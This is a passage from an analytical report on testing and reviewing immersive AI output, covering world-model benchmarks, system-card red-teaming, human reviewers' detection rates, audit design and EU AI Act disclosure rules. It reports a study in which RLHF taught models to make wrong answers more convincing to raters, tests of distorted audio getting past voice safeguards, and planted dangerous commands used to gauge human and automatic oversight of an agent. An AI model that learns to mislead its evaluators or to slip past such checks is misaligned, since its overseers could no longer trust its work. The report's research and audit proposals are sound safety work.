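| Model | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, whole video | Position, first 30 seconds | Position, whole video |
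| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |

These outcome scores are low. The full videos last about two minutes, and roughly 40% of the attempts in them fail. If each attempt had a single yes-or-no outcome, a program that always showed success would score about 60. Only GE-Sim 2.0 matched that over the full video, and it had the advantage of earlier training on a similar robot. The comparison is rough because some attempts have several criteria, and one wrong outcome can make later ones wrong too. But it suggests that these models are poor at predicting when an action will fail.

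A model can also reproduce the robot's movement well and still get the result wrong. In one drawer task, a generated video scored 80.8 for position around the end of the attempt but 0 for the outcome, because it showed a drawer still open after the robot had closed it. When a control program rather than a person steered the robot, IRASim scored slightly higher than GE-Sim 2.0 on outcomes (62.2 against 57.0), although GE-Sim 2.0 was far better on position. Someone who judged the models by how accurately the arm moved could therefore pick the one with more wrong results.

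Such errors matter to engineers who use a world model to test a robot's control program before trying it on a real machine. If the model shows grasps succeeding that would fail in reality, the engineers will approve a program that drops things. Someone practising a repair in a generated workshop could also learn a technique that doesn't work.

WorldOracle also used human judges to check that its scores made sense. Duan and colleagues asked 119 people to choose the better of two generated videos, and their choices agreed with the scores 88% to 93% of the time. These people could see the real recording alongside, so the study did not test whether they could find errors unaided. Showing the generated video to another group without the recording, and asking whether the robot had really picked up the fruit, would measure how convincing the errors are.

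Genie was not among the seven models tested, so it might do better or worse than they did. Google DeepMind describes an early experiment in which another of its models, Gemini 4 Argon, plans a robot's task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation runs. If a caption describes the robot lifting a cup, Genie may tend to show the cup rising whether or not the grip would hold. Replaying failed attempts from real robots would be a good way to test this.

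### What developers test now

AI developers publish system cards or model cards, which describe a model and the safety tests they ran on it. For voice, image and video models, these tests mainly check whether the model produces content that violates the developer's policies.

OpenAI had internal and external red teams attack GPT-Live, its family of voice models, in several languages. They first tested a version with no safety training, then completed two more rounds as the safeguards improved. They tried to elicit impersonations, scams and manipulation, among other things, and tested whether distorted audio would get past the safeguards. In a separate evaluation, OpenAI used difficult prompts that its earlier voice models had not always handled well. The score for illicit behaviour rose from 0.74 to 0.97, while the score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82. These scores rate the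 model's replies, so they don't measure how attached users became to the voice.

For images, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports an automated test with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The system showed the user such a picture for 1.09% of the prompts with one version of the model and 1.41% with the other. OpenAI warns that, without safeguards, the images' greater realism could make deepfakes more convincing. The test did not measure how many viewers believed the pictures.

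OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a similar approach for video with sound. Automated systems scanned frames, captions and audio transcripts, and stopped between 95.1% and 99.7% of unsafe videos in each of five categories: sexual content, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism. OpenAI acknowledges that some deceptive content depends heavily on context and is hard for classifiers to detect. It relies on watermarks and other records of a video's origin to help with those cases.

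Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes automated attacks on a video model and red-teaming by specialists from outside the development team. The model can change what a person says in an existing video, but Google DeepMind has restricted this feature while it studies how to offer it safely.

Some testers do experience the output much as a user would. Red-teamers who talk to a voice model hear its hesitations and friendly tone, and Genie's trusted testers presumably walked around its worlds. But red-teamers are trying to make the system misbehave, so they are poorly placed to notice being misled. In Groh's experiments, people who knew that half the speeches were fabricated judged them under very different conditions from people who had simply been asked what came to mind.

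OpenAI's 2024 safety work on GPT-4o included a study of whether AI voice clips and conversations changed people's political views (*GPT-4o System Card*). There seems to be no published pre-release test in which people explored a model's output in a headset and then reported what they believed.

### The case for relying on existing tests

Developers have good reasons to think that existing tests cover most serious harms. A sexual image of a real person is harmful on a phone or in a headset, and a classifier can recognise it in a frame from either. Voice testing already includes scams and impersonation. Developers also adjust their rules for more realistic media, and OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* describes doing so when motion and sound are added. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation separately, as it does weapons and cyberattacks.

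A visit to a generated world still lasts only about a minute, and most people will probably watch it as video on an ordinary screen. Someone who has just typed a description of a courtyard is unlikely to think that the courtyard exists. The evidence that immersion itself makes people miss more errors is weak, so a developer could spend a lot on headset studies and find no effect.

Ordinary safeguards don't always work. *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content*, by the campaign group Ekō, reports that its researchers set up teenagers' accounts and needed only a few clicks to generate videos of school shootings and drug abuse. A developer with a fixed budget could reasonably fix that before measuring users' beliefs about simulated town halls.

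This argument is strongest for content that is harmful in itself and much weaker for errors, since a picture of a robot holding a fruit doesn't break any policy. Now that developers can build Genie 4 into their own products, users are also less likely to know that a world is generated. A student who opens a lesson about ancient Rome didn't write the prompt and may not know which parts came from a historian.

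Filtering could also be harder when a world is generated live. OpenAI can check a finished Sora video before the user sees any of it. A world model running at 24 frames a second has about 42 milliseconds to produce each frame, and a filter that checked every frame before it was shown would have to finish within that time or add a delay. The system could still check the user's typed instructions, or stop the world a moment after something forbidden appeared. Google DeepMind wrote that Genie 3's open-ended, real-time generation brings new safety challenges.

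### Testing a place instead of a picture

A tester can inspect all of a generated image, but in a generated world they see only the views along the route they take. With four possible moves each second, a one-minute visit has 4⁶⁰ possible routes, or about 10³⁶. Most differ only trivially, but the tester still can't try them all. If something objectionable appears on 1% of visits, a tester has about an 18% chance of seeing it in 20 visits and needs about 300 visits to raise that chance to 95%.

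Testers therefore need to choose routes that are likely to expose errors. They could look at the sky and back, as players of Oasis did, or leave a room and return to see whether the door has moved. They could also walk to the edge of a source photograph and turn round. Software agents could make many more visits than people. Google DeepMind already sends an agent called SIMA into Genie's worlds to carry out tasks, and Engadget's *Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* notes that the company has presented the technology mainly as a way to train such agents. Recording every movement and instruction would let people replay a failure if the developer also saved the model's random settings.

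Testers also need to check for errors that build up over time. In WorldOracle, even the best model's combined score on the AgiBot robot fell from 86.1 after 10 seconds to 63.4 after two minutes. A filter that checks one frame at a time won't detect this decline. Suppose the town hall has a public gallery when the visitor enters and a blank wall in its place a minute later. Both frames show an ordinary room, so testers can find the error only by comparing them. They could photograph a set of features at the start of a visit and again every 20 seconds, then count the changes that nobody asked for.

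A contradiction in an AI-generated building might help visitors by giving them a reason not to trust it. A world that always shows a gallery the real building lacks is more misleading than one where the gallery comes and goes, but developers who measure only consistency could count it as an improvement. They therefore also need to compare the world with a floor plan or some other record of the real place.

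A world that misleads through its arrangement is harder still to test for, because a classifier would find nothing forbidden in any frame. The Swiss Hyperloop ride made no false statement about safety, but its passengers arrived in Geneva unharmed, which could suggest that the system is safe. A builder with an interest in the town hall's restoration could fill the chamber with sunlight and cheerful citizens and leave out the damp and the empty seats.

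In AR, virtual content can mislead because of the real surroundings in which it appears. In 2025, researchers at Duke University gave a mixed-reality demonstration in which virtual content altered the signs that users saw. The words on an altered sign may be harmless in themselves but mislead because of the real sign's wording or location. A test that examines only the virtual content can miss this deception, so testers have to compare what the user sees through the glasses with what is actually there.

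A red team could test for this kind of influence by building two versions of the same place, one neutral and one arranged to promote a conclusion. People who don't know the test's purpose would each visit one version, perhaps with the task of finding the council chamber. Afterwards, they would say what they thought of the restoration plan and whether anything seemed slanted. If the arranged version changed its visitors' opinions and few of them noticed a slant, the developer would have found a problem that a list of forbidden content would not cover.

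The same visitors could answer questions about facts. Before the test, someone would list features of the real hall and features that the model invented. Visitors would say which ones they believed were real and how sure they were, and a comparison group would read a description with the same features. Some visits should use a headset and others a screen, all following the same recorded route, so that a difference in belief can't come from people having seen different rooms. A recorded route takes away the visitor's control, so a further group would need to explore freely. Afterwards, the researchers would have to tell everyone which features were false, and check a week later that the correction had lasted.

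Such a study would be slow compared with the current pace of release. Google opened Genie 4 to subscribers 22 days after announcing it. If 30% of readers believed a false feature was real, detecting a rise to 40% among headset users would take about 360 people in each group, each judging one feature. To keep the work manageable, a developer could run one large study for each kind of equipment, then repeat it when the output became much more realistic or visits became much longer. It could start with worlds that teach history or copy real streets, where users have most reason to take what they see as fact.

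## How human reviewers could check immersive AI output

Developers also rely on people's judgement before and after the release tests. During training, people rate a model's outputs, and the model learns from those ratings. After release, reviewers check samples of what the model did for users. People who use an AI agent may also have to approve each action before the agent takes it, such as deleting files or sending messages. Most of the evidence on how well people do these jobs comes from text, code and pictures on ordinary screens.

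### What raters miss, a model can learn

For *WorldPhy* (2026), four people with robotics experience judged about 2,000 generated videos of robots handling objects. They gave each video a pass or fail on six aspects of its physics and on whether it followed the instruction. Physical errors in such videos can be brief and small, so a "fail" alone may not show what went wrong. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra therefore wrote a reason for each fail, which the raters checked. If the model couldn't explain a fail, the raters looked at the video again. The results became training data for software that scores videos automatically.

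GPT-6 Astra explained only the items that raters had marked as fails, so the procedure can remove false alarms but cannot catch errors the raters missed. The scoring software may also learn to miss those errors.

*PhyGround* (2026) trained its raters to distinguish what looks plausible from what is physically correct. It also compared each rater with others who had judged the same videos. The comparison helps find careless raters, but it can't reveal an error that every rater misses, because their judgments would still agree.

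Training on human ratings can also make errors harder to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce outputs that people rate highly. The training made the models' wrong answers more convincing without making the models better at their tasks. People were wrong 31.3% of the time when they evaluated programs the models wrote before the training, and 45.7% of the time when they evaluated programs written afterwards.

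Those outputs were text and code, but raters in headsets could have a similar effect on generated places. They would mark down floating cups and drifting staircases, and training would gradually remove such flaws. They would probably miss the town hall's false gallery unless they had a floor plan. The model would then generate worlds with as many false features as before but fewer signs that anything was wrong.

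Reviewers who check samples after release will tend to miss what users missed if they experience the output exactly as users did, and the developer will conclude that there are few errors. When people approve an agent's actions, any mistake they approve takes effect at once. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that how closely people supervise agents depends partly on trust and time pressure, and that repeated approval may reflect fatigue.

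### Text is no safe baseline

Reviewers could escape a headset's influence by reading a transcript, but people accept plenty of errors in text too.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an AI changed people's answers. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them by text message with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When nobody told participants the correct answers, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong AI persuaded them 21% of the time and the always-right one 67%. They had learned how far to trust a particular AI, but had not necessarily become better at recognising a wrong argument.

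*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose them because the language model nearly always got them wrong. Participants could always say that they didn't know. In the first experiment, 36% of answers were "don't know" or similar without AI, compared with 6% when people could consult it. In a repeat, the share fell from 44% to 3%.

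When people weren't paid for accuracy, they got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% with AI available. Their average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, though only one of the experiments measured confidence. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed.

Financial incentives helped a little. In the fourth experiment, some people won or lost ten cents per answer and saw a reminder of this at every question. Among those with AI, the incentives raised correct answers from 11% to 16% and "don't know" answers from 2% to 8%. But people with the same incentives and no AI answered "don't know" 41% of the time. Paying reviewers for accuracy might therefore restore only part of their caution.

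Because the AI was almost always wrong, the experiments don't show how people would do with an assistant that is usually right. They also can't separate people's ability to tell good advice from bad (sensitivity) from their general willingness to accept advice (criterion). Someone who accepted everything would score about the same as someone who tried to judge the advice and failed.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in what people do while they work. Their 77 participants used a chatbot to help them rank items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give a wrong ranking, change 11 facts in the article, include 20 false details about the trip and defend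 its errors. They measured overreliance by how much of the false information remained in the finished summary and trip plan, and by how much worse people did on the survival task with the chatbot than without it.

A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, and software grouped similar stretches of activity. Five patterns went with higher or lower overreliance.

| Activity | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
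| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying (trip) | Five or six pastes a minute, often whole paragraphs | One to three, sometimes edited afterwards |
| Starting (article and trip) | No clear pattern | Reads the task closely first |
| Consulting the chatbot (survival) | Looks at its answer before each ranking | Reads its answer, then ranks alone |
| Moving around the page (article) | Scrolls broadly, then pastes a long passage | Edits specific places |
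| Hesitating (survival) | Pauses, questions the chatbot, then accepts its answer | No clear pattern |

The last pattern is the most worrying for review, because these people had doubts and accepted the wrong answer anyway. But there were only nine such cases. Participants were also told to use the chatbot and warned that they might earn less if they didn't take the task seriously, so some may have copied its answers out of obedience.

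A developer might use such patterns to notice when a reviewer has stopped checking. Headset users don't paste paragraphs, so the developer would need other signs, such as whether reviewers return to a feature or open the floor plan. It would then have to test whether reviewers who do these things miss fewer errors.

### A written record beside the experience

A reviewer could use a transcript of everything the AI said and a scene record of what it displayed, where and when. The reviewer could then reread the dates the guide gave, or notice that it described the same staircase as oak in one room and marble in another.

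A transcript leaves out much of what the user saw and heard. If an assistant in AR glasses says "it's this one", the transcript doesn't show which valve the arrow marked. It also omits a virtual guide's tone of voice and the sunlight in a rendered council chamber. A scene record can include the arrow's position and how close the guide stood, but a reviewer who reads "0.4 metres" may not realise that visitors felt crowded. A world generated frame by frame has no list of objects to record, so its scene record would be mostly video. People were also better at spotting fabricated speeches when they had sound and video than when they had only transcripts.

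Studies of building design suggest that different formats expose different errors. Umair and colleagues planted errors in the design of a four-storey building. They found that 81% of people using a headset noticed a staircase that clashed with a beam, compared with 52% of those using paper drawings. Paper did slightly better for bathroom windows at the wrong height, at about 61% to 53%, but that difference was not significant. The headset group also finished sooner, in 17.5 minutes on average compared with 24.7 on paper. In a study by Horvat and colleagues, teams found fewer problems in headsets than on desktop screens, and the mix of problems was also slightly different.

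Gustafsson, Roupé and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Design Review Efficiency and Cognitive Load* that people reviewed a building design best in VR, less well with a 3D model on a screen, and worst with 2D drawings. They also felt more confident in VR and with the 3D model than with the drawings. Everyone reviewed the same design in all three formats, so what they noticed in one could have helped them in the next. Still, these results are a good reason to let reviewers keep using VR.

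A second format helps more if it exposes errors that the first one hides. Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of errors in the headset and another catches 60% from the record. If their misses are unrelated, together they would catch 84%. If the same errors are hard to see in both formats, the total could stay at 60%. A second reviewer can also add false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of the correct items, together they could flag 19%.

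Checking both the transcript and the headset version means reviewing everything roughly twice. One person could do both, but anyone who reads the transcript first will know what to look for in the headset and will no longer experience the scene as a user would. Two people can avoid this by working separately and then comparing the problems they found.

### Comparing the AI's claims with the scene

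Software could do some of the comparing, as Chen and Kristensson recommended after their scene-editing study. When an AI says it has moved a building, a program can look up the building's coordinates or, if there are none, look for the building in the video. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) checks generated videos by answering a fixed set of questions about each one, and uses ratings from 15 trained people to test automatic judges. Agreement with those ratings is a useful test, but it can't show that a judge catches errors the people missed.

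An automatic check caught far more dangerous commands than people did in a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the test replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these (13.6%), and the automatic check blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%).

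These results favoured a product that Anthropic was about to make the default, and the testers were not protecting their own projects. The comparison also covered only dangerous commands, so it did not measure the false-alarm rate, which readers need to interpret the 89%.

A dangerous command is easier to check than a virtual building, because much of the danger is visible in the command's wording. Software that compares an AI's claims with the scene can catch contradictions, such as a report of an edit the AI never made, but it misses errors that appear in both. If an AI guide says that a town hall had a gallery and the scene wrongly includes one, the software would need a floor plan of the real building to detect the mistake. Someone would have to find and enter a plan for each place.

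### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers may check AI output better if they commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. In AR, a reviewer could pick out the right valve before the AI's arrow appears. In a virtual building, they could list what looks wrong before reading an automatic checker's results.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether the timing of an AI's assessment affects people's judgements. In the first of two experiments, 150 people read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty. Some saw an AI's assessment before judging and others saw it afterwards. The AI was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third. People were less accurate when they saw the wrong assessment before judging.

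Deciding before seeing the AI's answer doesn't always improve the final result. In one experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. When the advice appeared beside the photographs, people accepted wrong advice on 2.12% of all trials. In another condition, they decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They then accepted wrong advice on 0.9% of all trials, but on a further 1.92% they had already made the same mistake as the AI, so they saw nothing that might make them reconsider. Together, these shared errors made up 2.82% of trials, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

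The method therefore works best when people and the AI make different mistakes. They may make the same mistakes when a virtual place is convincing. For example, a reviewer and an automatic checker could both accept the gallery because many council chambers have one.

People can also abandon a correct judgement after committing to it. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted medical images before seeing feedback from an AI. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a 9.6-point fall among students. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who had been more confident beforehand were less likely to switch to a conflicting answer from the AI. Such confidence helps reviewers keep correct answers but also makes their mistakes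 harder to correct.

Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but not enough to rely on. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

Making reviewers resist the AI doesn't help if they resist correct and wrong advice alike. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people rejected correct advice on 20.8% of trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, so their rejections introduced more errors than they fixed. How the advice was presented affected how often people followed it, but not how well they told correct advice from wrong.

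Another option is to hide the AI's answer and ask people smaller questions about parts of the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared the two approaches on 122 difficult questions, 76 of which the AI had got wrong. Seeing the AI's answers helped people on the questions it had got right, but made no meaningful difference on the others. People who answered smaller questions without seeing the AI's answers did not show this pattern. For the town hall, one reviewer could count the doors in the virtual chamber and another could count them on the plan, with neither hearing what the guide said. Someone has to divide up every task this way, which is slow, and they may overlook a question.

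### Planting errors to measure reviewers

A developer can measure how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some and counting how many they catch. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, which could mean either that they are careless or that nearly all the requests are harmless. When Anthropic planted dangerous commands among the requests, people missed obvious dangers. Their detection rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

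People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action let through about 40% of these excessive actions. Another group first wrote standing rules, but mostly chose to have the system ask them each time. They let through about 60%, usually by approving the action when asked.

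Errors were more common in Yan's experiment than in Anthropic's test, which may partly explain why the miss rate was 40% in the first and 86% in the second. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were overreach, and participants had just practised judging examples. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of routine ones. A developer that puts many errors in an audit may therefore overestimate how many its reviewers catch in ordinary work.

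Planted errors have other drawbacks. If they are cruder than real ones, reviewers will learn to recognise them, and the detection rate will overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. The developer also has to remove every planted error before users see the output, and tell reviewers afterwards which features were false, or they may go on believing those features were real. This debriefing also gives reviewers correct answers, which they rarely get for real output. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments adjusted their trust to the AI's record only when they saw the correct answers.

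### An audit of the virtual town hall

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its reviewers miss more errors in a headset than in a written description. It picks 40 features of the real town hall that it can check against surviving plans, such as the number of doors in the chamber, and prepares a true and a false version of each. Every reviewer judges all 40 features, 10 false and 30 true. Half the reviewers tour the building in a headset and half read about it, and all of them can consult the same plans. The developer varies which features are false and uses each false version in both formats, so that neither format gets the easier errors.

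Some errors can't go into this comparison because they exist only in the immersive version, such as a guide's voice coming from the wrong side of the room or a staircase that feels too steep to climb. The headset tour can include a few of these, but the developer should score them separately.

Suppose readers catch 80% of the false features and the developer wants to be able to detect a fall to 65% in the headset. It uses a two-sided test at the 5% level and wants an 80% chance of finding a fall of that size if there is one. The usual formula for the number of independent judgements in each format is:

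n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.80, p₂ is 0.65, and p̄ is their average, 0.725. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The first square root is about 0.631 and the second about 0.622, so:

n = (1.96 × 0.631 + 0.84 × 0.622)² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 3.10 ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 138

One person's judgements aren't independent. A tired reviewer misses several errors in a row, and one who knows old buildings catches most of them. With 10 false features each, 14 reviewers per format would be enough if every judgement were independent. If each reviewer either caught all 10 or missed all 10, the last nine judgements would add nothing to the first, and the developer would need 138 reviewers per format.

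Real reviewers are somewhere in between. The standard adjustment multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per reviewer and ρ (rho) is how strongly one reviewer's judgements resemble each other, from 0 to 1.

| ρ | Multiplier | False features to judge, per format | Reviewers per format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 138 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 263 | 27 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 511 | 52 |
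| 1 | 10 | 1,380 | 138 |

A small pilot would give a rough value for ρ. (Judgements of the same feature resemble each other too, because some errors are easy for everyone. The analysis should allow for this, and 40 features are much better than five.)

The rate at which reviewers wrongly flag the 30 true features shows whether a fall to 65% comes from lower sensitivity or greater reluctance to object. Suppose readers wrongly flag 10% of them, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.1. If headset reviewers also flag 10%, their d′ is about 1.7. If they flag only 4%, their d′ is still about 2.1.

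By the same formula, distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 10% from one of 4% takes about 283 independent judgements of true features in each format. Each reviewer judges 30 true features, so with ρ at 0.1 the multiplier is 3.9 and the developer needs 37 reviewers per format, compared with 27 for the false features alone. A third group of 37, using the headset with a transcript beside it, would test whether the written record helps.

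A quarter of the features in this audit are false, probably far more than in ordinary output. To learn how reviewers perform when errors are rare, the developer could plant a single error in a routine session. With a different reviewer each time, the developer would need 138 such sessions in each format to detect the same fall.

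## Labels, warnings and the law inside a headset

A developer's reviewers see only a sample of what its AI tells people. For everything else, users rely on their own judgement and on whatever the company discloses. In the European Union, the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have required companies to disclose some things since 2 August 2026. These duties mostly concern where content comes from, but a customer given a wrong measurement needs to know that it is wrong.

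Suppose a furniture shop sells through a VR headset. An AI model generates the showroom, and a human-looking AI assistant walks the customer round it. The customer has an alcove 200 centimetres wide and asks about a sofa. The assistant says the sofa is 190 centimetres wide, but it is 220.

### Telling the customer that the assistant is an AI

The Act separates providers, who develop an AI system or have it developed and market it under their own name, from deployers, who use it professionally. In the example, a software company provides the assistant and the showroom generator, and the shop deploys them.

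Article 50(1) requires the provider to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the main guide to applying this rule, list AI avatars in virtual reality among the systems covered. The guidelines don't bind the courts.

The duty does not apply if it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission would limit this exception to cases with almost no doubt. A computer-controlled character in a single-player game can qualify, but a realistic avatar or humanlike voice in VR or AR does not, because users, particularly children, older people and people with disabilities, may not easily tell it from a human.

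The sofa assistant therefore has to identify itself, which it could do by saying "I'm an AI" in its greeting. "Hello, I'm your shopping assistant" would not be enough, because the Commission regards generic references to an "assistant" as unclear. A line in the terms and conditions or a watermark that only software can read would also not be enough on its own.

One prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier situations, including long interactions in "sensitive or immersive contexts", and gives emotional distress and addiction-like behaviour as examples. It is unclear whether browsing sofas for ten minutes would count simply because the customer is wearing a headset. The assistant must also disclose that it is an AI whenever the customer asks or seems confused.

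One stated purpose of disclosing that a speaker is an AI is to prevent overreliance. A customer who hears "I'm an AI" might decide to check a product's width, but the disclosure gives them no more reason to check that than the price, the fabric or the delivery date.

### Marking the showroom

Under Article 50(2), providers must mark AI-generated text, sound, images and video so that software can detect them. The European Commission counts VR and AR as video because they consist of images that change over time. The mark goes on the finished output, not the 3D mesh behind it.

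The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July and gave providers four more months to mark the output of systems they were already selling. That period ended on 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Another firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

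Live virtual worlds may be exempt from the marking duty. The European Commission accepts that a provider may leave short-lived, real-time content unmarked if marking isn't technically feasible, nobody records or distributes the content, and users know that AI made it. A notice at the start of the session can meet the last condition. But Google DeepMind already watermarks all of Genie 4's video and sound, which makes it harder to argue that marking a live world is infeasible. A smaller provider could still argue that no such tool was for sale.

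The marking duty also depends on the technology behind the showroom. The Commission gives a rendered frame as an example of content outside the duty. If ordinary graphics software drew the sofa from a designer's 3D model, the picture would probably need no mark, even if someone had entered the wrong width. The customer would see the same undersized sofa whether AI or ordinary software produced it.

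### When a sofa is a deepfake

Deployers have a separate duty under Article 50(4) to label deepfakes in a way that people can perceive without any tool. The legal definition covers AI-generated images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, and "objects" to include consumer goods.

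One of its examples resembles the sofa example. An AI-generated picture of a product in an advertisement is a deepfake if it can mislead people about the product's appearance or characteristics. An image of a real car against an AI-generated background is not a deepfake, as long as the advertisement doesn't mislead anyone about the car.

If the showroom draws the sofa 190 centimetres wide, the shop has to label the picture. If the sofa appears at its true width and only the assistant's answer is wrong, the picture probably needs no label. The shop's duty therefore depends on an error it may not know about, because the Commission's test is objective and doesn't require an intention to deceive. The assistant may need a label anyway if customers could mistake it for a real person. In practice the shop would be wise to label everything, though the "AI-generated" label would then also cover the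 furniture shown at the right size, which is most of it.

A lighter rule applies to works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. Their makers must still disclose deepfakes, but may do so in a way that doesn't hamper people's enjoyment. The Commission mentions a virtual reality scene as one setting that can shape what an audience expects, but it excludes purely commercial or informative content from the lighter rule and treats works that are both informative and creative as informative. A shop could not use the lighter rule just because its showroom was beautiful. The virtual town hall, if shown as a history lesson, would probably need a full label too, even with actors and music.

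Under the Act, publishers must label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. According to the Commission, this review must include fact-checking. The Act has no equivalent exemption for deepfakes, so a museum that checked every room of its virtual town hall against the surviving plans would have to use the same label as one that checked none. I think that is defensible, because a checked reconstruction is still not a recording, but visitors can't use the label to choose between the two museums.

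### Who answers for the 30 centimetres

The rules that deal most directly with the sofa's width are older and not specific to AI. The European Commission notes that EU consumer law prohibits misleading actions and omissions about a product's main characteristics, and requires traders to describe those characteristics clearly before a sale. A sofa's width is surely one of those characteristics. The rules apply whether the customer read the figure, heard it from an avatar or walked round a virtual sofa of the wrong size.

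A case from outside the EU shows how this can work without any special rule for AI. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, discussed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, concerned misleading information from a text chatbot on the airline's website. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on the site. By the same reasoning, the furniture shop couldn't defend itself by pointing to a product page that gave the width as 220 centimetres. The case doesn't bind European courts, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the chatbot lacking a body.

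Courts have been less forgiving of professionals who rely on AI. Several have sanctioned lawyers for failing to verify citations that AI had fabricated. It seems right to expect more checking from a lawyer than from someone buying a sofa, and the most from the shop selling it.

Liability is a limited safeguard because it compensates only customers who discover the error, and someone who never measures the sofa may never complain. But unlike a label, it gives the shop a reason to find errors before customers do.

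### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act includes a ban on subliminal, manipulative or deceptive AI techniques. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Neurotechnologies Under The AI Act*, subliminal techniques are banned only if they materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the ban applies to both providers and deployers, and requires a causal link between the technique and its effects.

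Recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, help courts interpret the law but create no duties. The European Commission's *Recital 29* says virtual reality could make manipulation easier because it allows "a higher degree of control of what stimuli are presented". It also warns of deceptive techniques that still work on people who are aware of them. If that is right, telling people about a technique may not protect them from it.

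The wrong width would probably not breach the ban, because a made-up number from a language model is a mistake, and it would be a stretch to call that a technique. If the assistant learned from sales data to stand between customers and the size label, that would look much closer to what the ban describes, since Bird & Bird list misdirection among the examples in the official guidance on banned techniques. The headset makes this easier because the system knows where the customer is looking and can put the assistant in the way.

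Even then, the harm would have to be significant. Recital 29 includes harm to financial interests, but a sofa that the customer can send back is a small loss. A showroom that steered people into ruinous loans would be a stronger case. Article 5 therefore leaves out a lot of profitable, low-level deception, and consumer law has to deal with it. (The July amendment added bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, which are a separate problem.)

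### Do warnings make people catch errors?

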